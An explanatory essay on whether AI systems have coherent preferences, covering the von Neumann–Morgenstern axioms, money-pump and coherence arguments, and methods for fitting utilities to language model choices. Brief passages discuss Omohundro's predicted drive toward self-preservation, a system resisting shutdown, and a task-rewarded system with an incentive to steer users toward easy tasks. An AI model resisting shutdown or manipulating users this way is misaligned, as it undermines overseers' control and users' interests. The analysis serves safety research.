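# Testing whether AI systems have coherent preferences: expected utility as the default model

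## Preferences, utility functions and what coherence means

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It describes a chooser as assigning a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known form in 1944, and economists have used it ever since to model people and firms. Many AI researchers now use it as their default way to describe what an AI system wants, if it wants anything.

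*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two claims about expected utility theory. The descriptive claim is that an agent behaves approximately as if it were maximising a utility function. The normative claim is that being rational means maximising expected utility. A system could fit the description even if rationality didn't require it to, and a system that doesn't fit isn't necessarily defective. Tests of AI systems address the descriptive claim, which is much stronger than the claim that a system has preferences.

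### Preferences and rankings

An outcome here is a described state of the world that a system can be asked to rank against others. For example, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents language models with the outcome "You receive a pet parrot." A preference compares two outcomes. Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the chooser finds A at least as good as B. The chooser strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold.

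The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two views of what it means to prefer A. Some economists identify preference with choice, so that preferring A just is being disposed to pick it. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference affects what an experiment can find. On the first view, a chooser that has to pick something has, by definition, a preference or an indifference between any two options. On the second, the chooser may have formed no judgement about some pairs, and a forced choice will hide that.

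If the chooser can compare every pair of outcomes and its comparisons never run in a circle, then for any finite set of outcomes there is a utility function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. One can construct u by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and numbering them. This function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 3000 would represent the same preferences.

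An ordinal utility function, which only ranks outcomes, is enough to predict choices between sure things but not choices that involve chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry and unencumbered is best, being dry but carrying an umbrella is second, and being wet is worst. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the ranking of outcomes is the same.

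### Lotteries and the four axioms

To get numbers whose spacing means something, von Neumann and Morgenstern enlarged the set of things to be compared. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated or implied probabilities. Write pL + (1 − p)M for the lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise, where L and M may themselves be lotteries. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The four axioms constrain preferences among all such options:

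1. Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The chooser can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Violating this one exposes a chooser to a money pump, a series of trades that it finds acceptable one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p the chooser is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the thing in the middle.
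4. Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

Many people find the continuity axiom too strong. They say they would not accept any risk of death for a chance of winning ten pounds. Stefánsson replies in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-pound note, which carries a small risk of death.

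Some textbooks state independence in a weaker, one-way form. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* uses the two-way form above, and the second direction rules out some preferences that the one-way form allows. For example, a chooser might strictly prefer A for certain to everything else and be indifferent among all other lotteries. These preferences satisfy the one-way form, but no utility function fits them, because a 50% chance of A would need a higher expected utility than no chance of A.

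The theorem is that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) is the expected utility of L: the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility.

The proof also provides a way to measure utility. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the chooser is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence allows each prize in a more complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent best-or-worst gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility.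 The chooser prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and so ranks lotteries by expected utility. The converse, that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, needs almost no proof because averages of numbers obey them automatically. With independence, for example, the shared term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

The sketch collapses gambles within gambles into one overall chance, which assumes that the chooser cares only about the final probabilities. Stefánsson lists this assumption as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, but it tends to go unmentioned, and for a person it can seem too obvious to state. An experimenter should not take it for granted with a language model, because the model reads a description of the gamble, and "a 50% chance of a 50% chance" is a different text from "a 25% chance".

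Suppose a chooser assigns three outcomes the utilities u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.6 and u(C) = 0. It prefers B to an even lottery between A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the chance of A rises to 60%, the lottery is also worth 0.6 and the chooser is indifferent; above 60%, it prefers the lottery. An experimenter who knew none of these utilities could offer B against the lottery at different probabilities, find the switch at 60%, and conclude that B's utility is 60% of the way from C's to A's. The example also illustrates independence, because mixing both original options half and half with C leaves the preference unchanged. B becomes a 50% chance of B, worth 0.3, and the even lottery becomes a 25% chance of A, worth 0.25, so the chooser still prefers the option containing B.

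Utilities measured this way are cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. They are unique up to scale and zero point, so au + b, for any positive a and any b, represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Multiplying the utilities above by 10 and adding 5 gives A, B and C utilities of 15, 11 and 5. The even lottery then has a utility of 10, still below B, and a lottery with a 60% chance of A still ties with B, at 11. A utility of 0.6 therefore means nothing on its own, and it can't be equated with a utility of 0.6 in another system because the axioms supply no common unit.

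The theorem covers the infinitely many lotteries that could be built from the outcomes, so a finite set of questions can reveal a violation but can never certify that there are none. The theorem also shows only that a chooser who meets its conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. The *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry reports a standard objection that such a chooser can also be represented in other ways, for instance as failing to maximise expected utility while holding beliefs that break the laws of probability. So finding a utility function that fits a chooser's preferences does not show that anything inside the chooser computes or consults it.

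From here on, preferences are called coherent when a single utility function can represent them. How demanding this standard is depends on which axioms it requires, and authors differ on that. Mazeika and colleagues require only completeness and transitivity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models against all four axioms of expected utility theory, and found that models that write out their reasoning before answering comply more often than models that answer immediately. A system could therefore be coherent by Mazeika and colleagues' standard but fail the one Tak and colleagues applied, without the two findings conflicting.

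### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that an AI system "has a utility function" may mean that a ranking summarises its choices, that the system values lotteries at their expected utility, or that it acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

A chooser that ranks A over B over C and judges every lottery by its worst possible prize can rank sure outcomes consistently and still violate the continuity axiom. It prefers a sure B to a lottery with a 99.9% chance of A and a 0.1% chance of C, and it would still prefer B however small the chance of C, as long as it isn't zero. No utility function can therefore represent its choices between lotteries as maximizing expected utility. Tests that ask only about sure outcomes can't detect this, however many questions they include.

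A system can also value lotteries consistently without acting to bring about the outcomes it values. For example, a short program could store a table of utilities, calculate the expected utility of any two lotteries a user typed in, and print the better one. Its answers would satisfy all four axioms, but it would do nothing to bring A about.

A system's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. The experimenter states the probabilities in a lottery, but a system acting in the world has to estimate them, so a bad result may come from a bad estimate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone whose goal is fine but which sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. Levine adds that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's goals and its beliefs, because many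 pairings of goal and belief produce the same behaviour.

The study by Mazeika and colleagues is unusually useful here because they tested each claim separately. They presented 23 language models with pairs of outcomes from a main set of 500.

- For the ranking, they looked for cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed one.
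- For lotteries, they compared the utility fitted to a lottery with the average of the utilities fitted to its prizes. The gap shrank as models grew more capable.
- For action, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models it was, more than 60% of the time.

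The lottery test is a stronger test than it may seem. The researchers fitted utilities to choice frequencies using a model of noisy choice, so the lotteries could have failed to match their expected utilities. If the researchers had instead measured utilities by finding indifference points, as in the example with A, B and C, those particular lotteries would have matched by construction. However, the match is still imperfect, even though the gap shrinks. The museum test is the weakest of the three as evidence about action, since a model that names a painting is only answering another hypothetical question, with no painting at stake.

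### What a choice is when the chooser is a language model

A person who chooses between two holidays goes on one of them, but a language model produces text, so researchers have to decide which features of the text count as a choice.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Researchers elicit its preferences with prompts. Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes as option A and option B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only one of the two letters. The network assigns a probability to each letter, such as 0.7 to "A" and 0.3 to "B", ignoring the small probability assigned to other tokens. Software outside the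 network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the experimenter records the letter drawn.

A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At any other positive temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The 70–30 split becomes roughly 84–16 at a temperature of 0.5 and roughly 60–40 at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so anyone measuring preferences can't distinguish a 51–49 leaning from a 99–1 leaning.

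Researchers therefore often ask the same question many times at a temperature above 0 and count the answers, or read the probabilities directly where the model's provider exposes them. A small sample can give the wrong majority. If the true split is 60–40 in favour of A, ten samples will show a majority for B about one time in six. The repetitions also differ from asking a person ten times, because each run normally starts with no memory of the last, so the answers are separate draws from the same distribution.

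Models that reason before answering complicate this further. The software also samples the reasoning token by token, and the probability of "A" at the end depends on that reasoning. Two runs may end in opposite letters, each chosen with near certainty. The final token's probability in one run is then a poor guide to how often the model picks each letter, which can only be estimated from repeated runs.

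The axioms describe a relation that either holds or does not, but tests of a language model produce a frequency, so researchers need a rule for converting one into the other. They usually count the model as preferring A to B if it picks A more than half the time. A frequency near one half is then ambiguous, since it could reflect indifference, the absence of any preference, or a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

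One reason the same question gets different answers is the random draw. A researcher can make the draw repeatable by fixing its seed, the number that starts the random number generator. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running language models that accepts a seed with each request, for use at temperatures above 0. Fixing the seed guarantees the same draw again, but it doesn't show how likely that draw was.

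Responses still vary on ordinary servers at temperature 0, which should remove all variation. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can change the last digits of the result, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *The Unseen Variable* reports that when the company ran a single prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, a large open-weight model in the Qwen3 family produced 80 different texts. With the arithmetic rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 responses were identical. A long response can diverge at many points, so a one-letter answer should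 vary far less, and mainly when the two letters are almost equally likely.

Other differences arise from changes to the prompt. Swapping the order of the options, rewording an outcome or giving the model a role to play changes the probability of each answer. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Taking more samples of the same prompt averages out random variation but does not correct for a bias the prompt introduces, because that bias affects every sample.

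## Deciding whether to expect an advanced AI to maximise expected utility

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to have coherent preferences, at least once the systems are advanced enough. They reason that a system which doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and that developers, competitors and the system itself all have reasons to eliminate that waste.

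Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out this reasoning as an argument with two premises. The first is that violating any one of the four axioms leaves a chooser open to exploitation, because someone could offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI systems won't be open to such exploitation. Together they imply that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms and so, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Bales adds that this conclusion is useful only if it helps predict what the systems will do. He rejects both premises as they stand but thinks weaker versions are plausible.

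### Money pumps and dominated strategies

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of the three for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1, and it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The chooser accepts both times, since it prefers B to C and A to B. It now holds A again but has $3 less. If the trader repeats the cycle until it has run 100 times, the chooser will have lost $300.

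The chooser has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. It could have refused every offer and kept A and the $3. This criticism doesn't depend on whether anyone else thinks A is better than B, because any consistent ranking of the three would have prevented the loss.

The example relies on the chooser thinking only one trade ahead. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave after any refusal. It can then work out that if it ever holds B it will pay for A, so swapping C for B would leave it with A and $3 less than it started with. It would rather have C, so it pays $1 for C and stops there. By its own standards it has lost nothing, since it was willing to pay $1 for that swap. Philosophers have devised more complicated money pumps to exploit a chooser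 with this foresight, but those need further assumptions about how the chooser plans.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this style of argument into AI safety. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and would acquire drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. To illustrate cyclic preferences, he described a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. *Coherence theorems*, an online explainer on Arbital, generalises this example into the conjecture that if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy.

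The best-known version of the case comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving lives. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one child, and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save an expected 100 patients, then moving the money would save more lives. If no such improvement is possible, the spending will look as though the administrator had put a single price on a life, such as $500,000, even if nobody at the hospital has thought of that number, with an exception for large projects that the budget can't cover. A series of choices that trade the same things off at different rates can therefore cause a loss even when nobody is exploiting them.

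For the independence axiom, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that is common among people. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires

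u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀.

Halving both sides and adding 0.5u₀ gives

0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀ > 0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀,

which is the opposite of the second preference.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss that decides whether the chooser gets to play one of the first pair of gambles. A switch, currently set to the certain $1 million, determines which one it would play. Before the toss, the chooser has a 50% chance of $1 million, and it pays a cent to move the switch because it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lets it play, it has a 90% chance of $5 million and pays another cent to move the switch back, so it has spent two cents to return the switch to its original setting. If the coin doesn't let it play, it wins nothing and has lost a cent.

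Yudkowsky is more careful than some of the people who cite the essay. He concedes in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he recommends expected utility only as an "interim answer". He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that a machine much more capable than people might go in circles only in ways people can't see, and would then look coherent to them. If so, passing a human-written test would be weaker evidence of coherence in a very capable system than in a simple one.

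The continuity axiom differs from the others because, as Bales points out, nobody has produced a money pump for choosers that violate it. For example, a chooser that judges every lottery by its worst possible prize violates continuity, and will pay the same penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.001% risk of its worst outcome. This may be odd, but the chooser gets something it wants for its penny every time, so it has no guaranteed loss. Even if every other step of the money pump argument works, it supports only three of the four axioms. Bales suggests that researchers could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as they remember that they assumed it.

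### Does the conclusion predict anything?

In 2018 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion would be empty even if the argument for it succeeded. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the objection using a creature that only twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the creature makes exactly the twitches it makes, and 0 to every other history, then the creature maximises expected utility. The chooser that lost $3 can be described as maximising expected utility too, because it may have wanted to go from A to C to B and back to A. Similarly, a person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped. Since some utility function of this kind fits any behaviour, knowing that a system maximises one doesn't rule out any behaviour.

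The trick only works if utility can depend on the whole history. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers a system whose utility depends only on its final state. The system moves through a series of states, and each action has one certain result. Suppose it could move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. When it starts in state X, it ends in X, although it could have ended anywhere. If that behaviour is optimal, no state can be better than X. The same reasoning applies to every other state, so they must all have the same utility. The only utility function that fits is therefore a trivial one, which gives the system no reason to choose one action over another.

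The general proof extends this reasoning. Suppose that at some step the system moves to A from one position and to B from another, although both moves were available from both positions. If both choices are optimal, the endings the system reaches from A and from B must have equal utility. Each such inconsistency adds an equality, and if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. Some non-trivial utility function fits the behaviour unless these equalities link every possible ending, in which case only the trivial one does.

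For example, suppose a cleaning robot has two chargers and can reach either one from the kitchen or the hall. It always finishes at charger X when it starts in the kitchen and at charger Y when it starts in the hall. If utility depends only on where the robot finishes, X and Y must be equally good, and goals cannot explain the robot's behaviour. If utility may also depend on where the robot started, its behaviour can be explained as maximising utility.

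I think this settles most of the disagreement, because the objection and the theorem turn out to be compatible.

 

Expected utility theory makes predictions only once someone has fixed what counts as an outcome. In an experiment, the researcher does this by listing the outcomes. For example, a model that picks a pet parrot over $10 on Monday and $10 over the parrot on Tuesday is inconsistent only if the day isn't part of the outcome.

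The theorem doesn't show whether a given system cares about outcomes. Training could give a separate reason to think it does, since developers who reward a system for finishing tasks, however it does so, push it towards caring about results. Wentworth and Lorell also warn that their proof fails when the system is unsure which state it is in, as nearly every real system is.

### The dispute over completeness

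Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputed a different step. Yudkowsky and others had written as though mathematicians had proved that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that lose money for certain, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

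So completeness is the axiom to examine. A chooser violates it by having a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

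There is a money pump for this too. Let A be the egg with the dollar, B the album, and A-minus the egg without the dollar. The chooser prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between B and either version of the egg. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. The chooser has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

Unlike the chooser with the cycle, this one had no preference for either swap. Both were acceptable, but it could have declined them without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that such a chooser never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A-minus, which is worse than A, so it keeps the album and loses nothing.

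Thornley shows that the rule never forces the chooser to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such a chooser would foresee, for instance, that turning down an option would leave it with only worse ones, and would take the better option while it was available. If a chooser lacks that foresight and loses money, the fault may lie in its knowledge or planning rather than its preferences.

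The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had defended completeness in a 2022 book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, with a pump of the same A, B and A-minus form. His pumps for the other axioms depend on this defence because they assume that preferences are complete. The defence relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the chooser can still reach. Once the chooser has swapped A for B, A is out of reach and should no longer matter. If swapping B for A-minus would be acceptable to someone who had never owned A, it must also be acceptable to this chooser. A chooser with a gap in their preferences is therefore free to make both swaps and end up with A-minus, a sure loss compared with keeping A.

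Thornley's rule deliberately breaks this principle by requiring the chooser to remember what it turned down. Whether that is a defect depends on the question. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how advanced AI systems will behave, and a system with gaps in its preferences has good reason to adopt a rule that protects it from this kind of loss without making it worse off. Tan and colleagues go further, taking the rule as a reason to doubt that even rationality requires separability. They also cite Petersen (2023), who formalised the reply by proposing a rule for sequences of choices that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

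An expected utility maximiser automatically satisfies separability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes such an agent as ranking the branches ahead of it in a fixed way, regardless of its past choices. Anyone who doubts that AI systems will maximise expected utility has little reason to assume separability in advance.

Thornley's post drew many replies on the forums where it appeared. Some readers thought the title was misleading. They said that theorems always have conditions and that an informal summary needn't list them all. One reader objected that Thornley's claim holds only on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem". Thornley answered by quoting earlier authors who had stated the strong claim without the condition.

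Another commenter offered a small theorem of the kind that Thornley had said didn't exist. If an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall, then it can't have a cycle of strict preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter had already pointed out that giving the agent a price for every pair of worlds assumes completeness. By the end, the two agreed about what the theorems show and disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake. The title may be too strong, but nobody in the exchange proved that an agent that avoids losses must have complete preferences.

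Bales disagrees, and suspects in a footnote that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model behaviour, but doesn't argue the point at length. The disagreement may come partly from the definition of preference, because Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which leaves less room for gaps.

The rule also complicates testing. A chooser that follows it may refuse A-minus after giving up A, but accept A-minus if it has never been offered A. Someone who looked only at the last choice would see two different answers to the same question. A language model that starts every question with no memory of the last one can't follow the rule across questions, so it might go through the whole losing sequence even though no single conversation would reveal a defect.

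### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

Grace replies to Shah that even if no theorem requires advanced systems to be coherent, something may push them in that direction. Any behaviour could be coherent, but that doesn't make all behaviour equally likely. A system whose behaviour looks coherent may also have conflicting preferences internally.

Grace gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with one extra feature, which they can't use. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence optimal, but if the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

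Grace describes three ways for that reason to have an effect: the system may revise its own preferences, its makers may revise them, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. The likely result is a set of preferences close to the original ones, with less conflict among them. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It can't be overwhelming in every case, because humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

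Levine, writing in September 2026, gives a similar account of why AI systems might come to look like utility maximisers. Competition may remove agents that trade in circles, and reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine cautions that the trained system often doesn't have that reward as its utility function, especially when it works in conditions unlike those of its training. The developers' objective is coherent because they wrote it as a single number, but the system's preferences may differ from that objective and may not be consistent.

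Bales argues that a system would gain less than one might think from becoming fully immune to money pumps. An inconsistency does no harm if no one exploits it and ordinary events never trigger it. To exploit it, someone has to know about it, want to use it, and have the right things to trade. Someone who wants to take advantage of the system can usually find an easier way, such as lying to it.

Successful organisations seem to tolerate inconsistency as well. Bales gives the example of a company board that votes by majority. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies still decide this way despite strong competitive pressure, presumably because the cycles do little harm or because voting has advantages that outweigh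 the harm.

Developers who put effort into removing inconsistencies have less left for improving the system in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets, where ignorance might lose it far more money than cyclic preferences would. Bales adds that a system with cyclic preferences might not prefer to have a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will use resources to get A where the original system would have preferred C. This is a reason to doubt that systems will make their own preferences consistent, but not a reason to doubt that their developers will.

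Coherence also requires a lot of computation, because a system that maximises expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world has to compare an enormous number of possibilities. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Camara (2022), who showed that agents can make coherent choices in a reasonable amount of time with some simple classes of utility function, but not with a large class of others. An agent with one of the harder utility functions can either approximate it and accept some violations of the axioms, or obey the axioms strictly and give up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function. A system with limited computing power that is very good at getting what it wants might therefore be less coherent than one that is worse at it.

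Greater intelligence could even make coherence harder. Bales notes that many animals seem to come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, and suggests this may be because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive. The discussion as a whole still supports the claim that the risk of exploitation will push advanced systems to approximate expected utility maximisers more closely than they otherwise would. This will happen mostly in situations they meet often and where a loss is likely, and the approximation needn't be close.

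### Building agents that aren't coherent

Developers may also decide that they don't want full coherence. In 2024 Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable system that won't resist being turned off. A system that strongly prefers to keep working has a reason to resist. One that is exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down is hardly safer, because any small advantage to staying on will make it prefer that option. With a preferential gap, a small advantage still leaves the system with no preference either way. The gap alone isn't enough, because the system could still choose to resist, so the designer also has to specify how it chooses when it has no preference.

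Tan and colleagues extend the idea to systems that do many kinds of work. Suppose a system gets a separate reward for each task, meant to make it aim at whatever the user currently wants. If an easy task earns it 10 points, a hard one earns it 2, and it cares about its total, it has an incentive to talk the user into asking for easy tasks. Although each reward covers only one task, the system's preferences are complete across all tasks because a single total ranks everything. Tan and colleagues propose that such a system should have complete preferences within a task and gaps between tasks, so that it does each job well and has no preference about which job comes next.

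Someone might also want departures from expected utility other than gaps. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends training systems with absolute constraints, such as a duty not to kill that no amount of benefit can outweigh. To keep tiny risks from paralysing the system, Barrington rounds the expected violation of a duty, so that a small enough risk counts as zero. The resulting system violates independence, which Barrington illustrates with a gunman who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

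A gunman is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at someone. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill the target, but not pulling it will result in many other deaths. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten the target. If the gunman knew the first chamber was loaded, his duty not to kill would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to pull it. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing counts as zero, the chance of saving many people can make it right to pull. Barrington argues that systems with such constraints needn't behave irrationally and wouldn't face pressure from their environment to become expected value maximisers.

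Under these proposals, coherence is partly the developer's choice, which affects what a tester should expect. If a developer has trained a system to have preference gaps or absolute constraints, a violation of completeness or independence may be a sign that the training worked.

### What a tester can reasonably expect

The strongest case is for expecting few preference cycles. When a system frequently encounters certain outcomes, a cycle among them wastes resources in a way that training can detect and correct. This argument doesn't assume that the system's preferences are complete. The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest language models fits this expectation, though it doesn't show that pressure against waste is the cause. A tester has much less reason to expect consistency when the outcomes are unfamiliar or differ only slightly.

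It seems fair to give roughly even odds that an advanced AI's preferences will satisfy completeness. A system that remembers what it has turned down can avoid the money pump, so a capable system could have gaps in its preferences, but this doesn't show that any particular one does. Independence seems somewhat more likely than not to hold, especially for systems that can work through a gamble before answering. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models comply with the axioms more often, which is some evidence for this difference. Money pump arguments don't support continuity, so a tester who relies on it does so for convenience.

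The probability that a system satisfies all four axioms across everything it might face should therefore be low, since it can't be higher than the probability that the system satisfies the axiom least likely to hold. The probability that expected utility is a useful approximation over a limited range of outcomes can be much higher. It should also be higher for an agent trained on long tasks with real resources at stake than for a model trained only to predict text, because the agent has more often got worse results by being inconsistent.

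## Asking a model to choose and fitting a utility function to its answers

Only an experiment can show whether a utility function describes a particular model. Most experiments start with sure outcomes and introduce chance later. Researchers list outcomes, make the model choose between pairs of them, and look for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. If these utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting, this is evidence that the model's preferences are coherent in the weaker sense, meaning complete and transitive.

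### Collecting the choices

Mazeika and colleagues designed the version of this experiment that several later studies copied. Their 500 outcomes range from the trivial, such as the model receiving a kayak or spending three hours making an infographic about the history of mathematics, to the catastrophic, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 chat models released by the end of 2024 about these outcomes, 18 with downloadable weights and 5 proprietary.

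The researchers asked each forced-choice question ten times with the outcomes in each order, at a temperature of 1. If the model picked the kayak in 14 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 70% preference for the kayak. A model that always answered "A", whichever outcome A stood for, would get a 50% preference, which they read as indifference.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about all of them would take almost 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers instead asked about roughly 2N log₂(N) pairs, where N is the number of outcomes. That comes to 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, which is about twice as many comparisons as it takes to sort a list of N items when every comparison is reliable.

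They chose the pairs in stages:

1. They started with random pairs, arranged so that each outcome appeared in two of them, and fitted a first set of utilities to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they looked for those whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far.
3. They asked about 500 of these, fitted the utilities again, and repeated the process until they had used up the budget.

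Close pairs are more informative. If a model picks the same outcome in all 20 answers, the researcher learns only that the gap between the two outcomes is large, whereas a 12–8 split lets the researcher estimate its size. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number of pairs at random. They randomly chose the held-out pairs used to check the fit.

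### From frequencies to utilities

An ordinary utility function can't reproduce a 70% preference, because a chooser who follows it always picks the option with the higher utility. A random utility model can, because it adds noise. In the version psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each outcome has a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single value. The chooser behaves as if it drew one value from each curve and picked the outcome with the higher draw.

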